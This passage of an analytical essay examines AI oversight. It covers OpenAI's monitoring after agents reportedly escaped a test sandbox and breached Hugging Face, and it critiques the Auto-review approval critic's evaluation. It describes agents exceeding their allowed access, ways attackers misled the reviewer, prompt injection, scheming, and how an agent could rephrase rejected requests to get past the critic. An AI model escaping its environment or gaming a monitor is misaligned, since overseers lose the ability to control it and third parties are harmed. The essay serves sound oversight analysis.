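The same distinction applies to the monitoring that OpenAI expanded after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded incident with the new monitoring. In the replay, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. It also flagged a new incident, the September escape, within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing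 the alert three minutes later. That one success on a new incident is stronger evidence than the replay, but no one can tell from a public record of caught incidents how many went unnoticed.

### Auto-review: a real decision to rely on a critic

OpenAI had already decided in April 2026 to let a critic replace human approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results behind the decision. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. Users previously had to approve each action that went beyond the sandbox or give the agent full access. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent decides whether to approve each of these actions, considering what the user wanted and how much harm the action could do.

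In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

The main test of convenience used real requests from OpenAI's own staff, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. Users had approved all of these requests, so the remaining 0.9% is roughly a false-alarm rate. But Trębacz and colleagues say that users approve commands without fully understanding them, so some of those approvals were probably mistakes that the reviewer repeated. The result provides no evidence about misses, because a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. The approval rate for all actions was higher, at 99.93%, mainly because most actions never reached the reviewer.

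Real work contained too few dangerous requests to measure how often Auto-review missed them, so Trębacz and colleagues used artificial ones. Auto-review rejected 90.3% of requests in which an overeager agent was about to transfer data unintentionally, weaken security or do something irreversible. It also rejected 99.3% of requests caused by *prompt injection*, in which instructions in outside text hijack the agent. That figure covers only three categories of attack: running an attacker's code, exposing secrets and uploading data. The rate was 90.2% across all categories, which include destructive deletion and data tampering, according to a footnote.

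The miss rate is therefore about 14 times as high on the full set as on the three categories. If the test had five categories of equal size, Auto-review would have caught only about 77% of the attacks in the two categories that the main figure leaves out. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of the missed attacks because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. This may well be right, and some of the labels may have been wrong. But deleting data is one of the harms Auto-review is supposed to prevent, and a tester should decide which deletions are serious before seeing the reviewer's verdicts.

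A third test used MonitoringBench, a hard set of recorded agent sessions. Auto-review rejected at least one action in 96.1% of them. Rejecting any one action is an easier standard to meet than rejecting the harmful action itself.

Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many cases any of these tests contained. If the 90.3% came from 300 overeager requests, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 13%, which would fail the coding agent's criterion. They also report that people and automated attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The researchers were fixing these faults, but they don't say how hard the attackers searched or whether anyone searched again after the repairs.

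They also say that auto-review doesn't guarantee security and shouldn't be used as protection against *scheming*, in which a model hides its aims to get past oversight. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

The published tests also don't show how reliable Auto-review would be as a training reward, because Trębacz and colleagues describe it as a gate and don't mention training Codex on its verdicts. Even without training, an agent can learn from a rejection during a session, because the reviewer explains its reasons. If the reviewer misses 10% of bad requests and an agent tries three wordings of the same bad request, at least one will be approved 27% of the time, assuming the decisions are independent. They usually aren't, so the real figure could be lower, but an agent that learns from the explanations could also do better. OpenAI watches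 for attempts to game the reviewer and stops a session after repeated rejections.

The evidence supports using Auto-review in place of full access, where no one checks anything. It is less clear that Auto-review is safer than a careful person, though few people stay careful after dozens of requests. Using its verdicts as a training reward would need its own trial runs and recovery tests.

### False alarms and misplaced trust

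If a company responds to these results by making its critic stricter, the critic will interrupt people more, and they can turn it off. Before Auto-review, some Codex users avoided the constant approval requests by choosing full access. A sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had let the agent run any command that began with "python", which allows almost anything a program can do. One employee had set it to start new sessions with every check disabled.

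The company should therefore measure the critic together with the people who use it:

share of bad actions caught = share of actions the critic checks × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose a mild critic misses 10% of bad actions, and engineers leave it on for 95% of the agent's work. It catches 85.5% of the bad actions. A strict critic misses only 2% but raises so many false alarms that engineers turn it off for 40% of the work, so it catches 58.8%. It would probably catch even less in practice, because engineers are most likely to turn it off for the work that sets off the most alarms. If the company forbade them to turn it off, they might write exceptions that let risky commands through, as OpenAI's staff did.

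People may trust a critic's approval too much if it rarely interrupts them. Suppose engineers used to read every risky action and caught 60% of the bad ones, so 40% got through. The company then adds a critic that catches 90%. If the engineers read whatever the critic passes as carefully as before, only 4% of the bad actions get through. If they stop reading, 10% get through, which is still a large improvement from 40%.

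The improvement can disappear if the company also gives the agent more freedom. If the agent takes five times as many risky actions and nobody reads them, 50 bad actions get through for every 40 that did before. OpenAI introduced Auto-review partly so that its agents could work for longer without a person, and most internal use of the Codex desktop application now goes through it. Trębacz and colleagues take this growing use as a reason for more confidence. It shows that people find the reviewer convenient, but they would use it just as much if it missed faults that nobody noticed. The published results don't measure whether engineers now check the agent's work less closely.

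A company can run a small experiment to measure how the critic's approval affects engineers' reviews. In a test environment, it mixes known bad actions into a batch of work that the critic has passed, then asks engineers to review the batch and shows the critic's approval to only half of them. If engineers catch 60% of the bad actions without seeing the approval and 20% after seeing it, the company should use 20% when it estimates how much harm its engineers will prevent.
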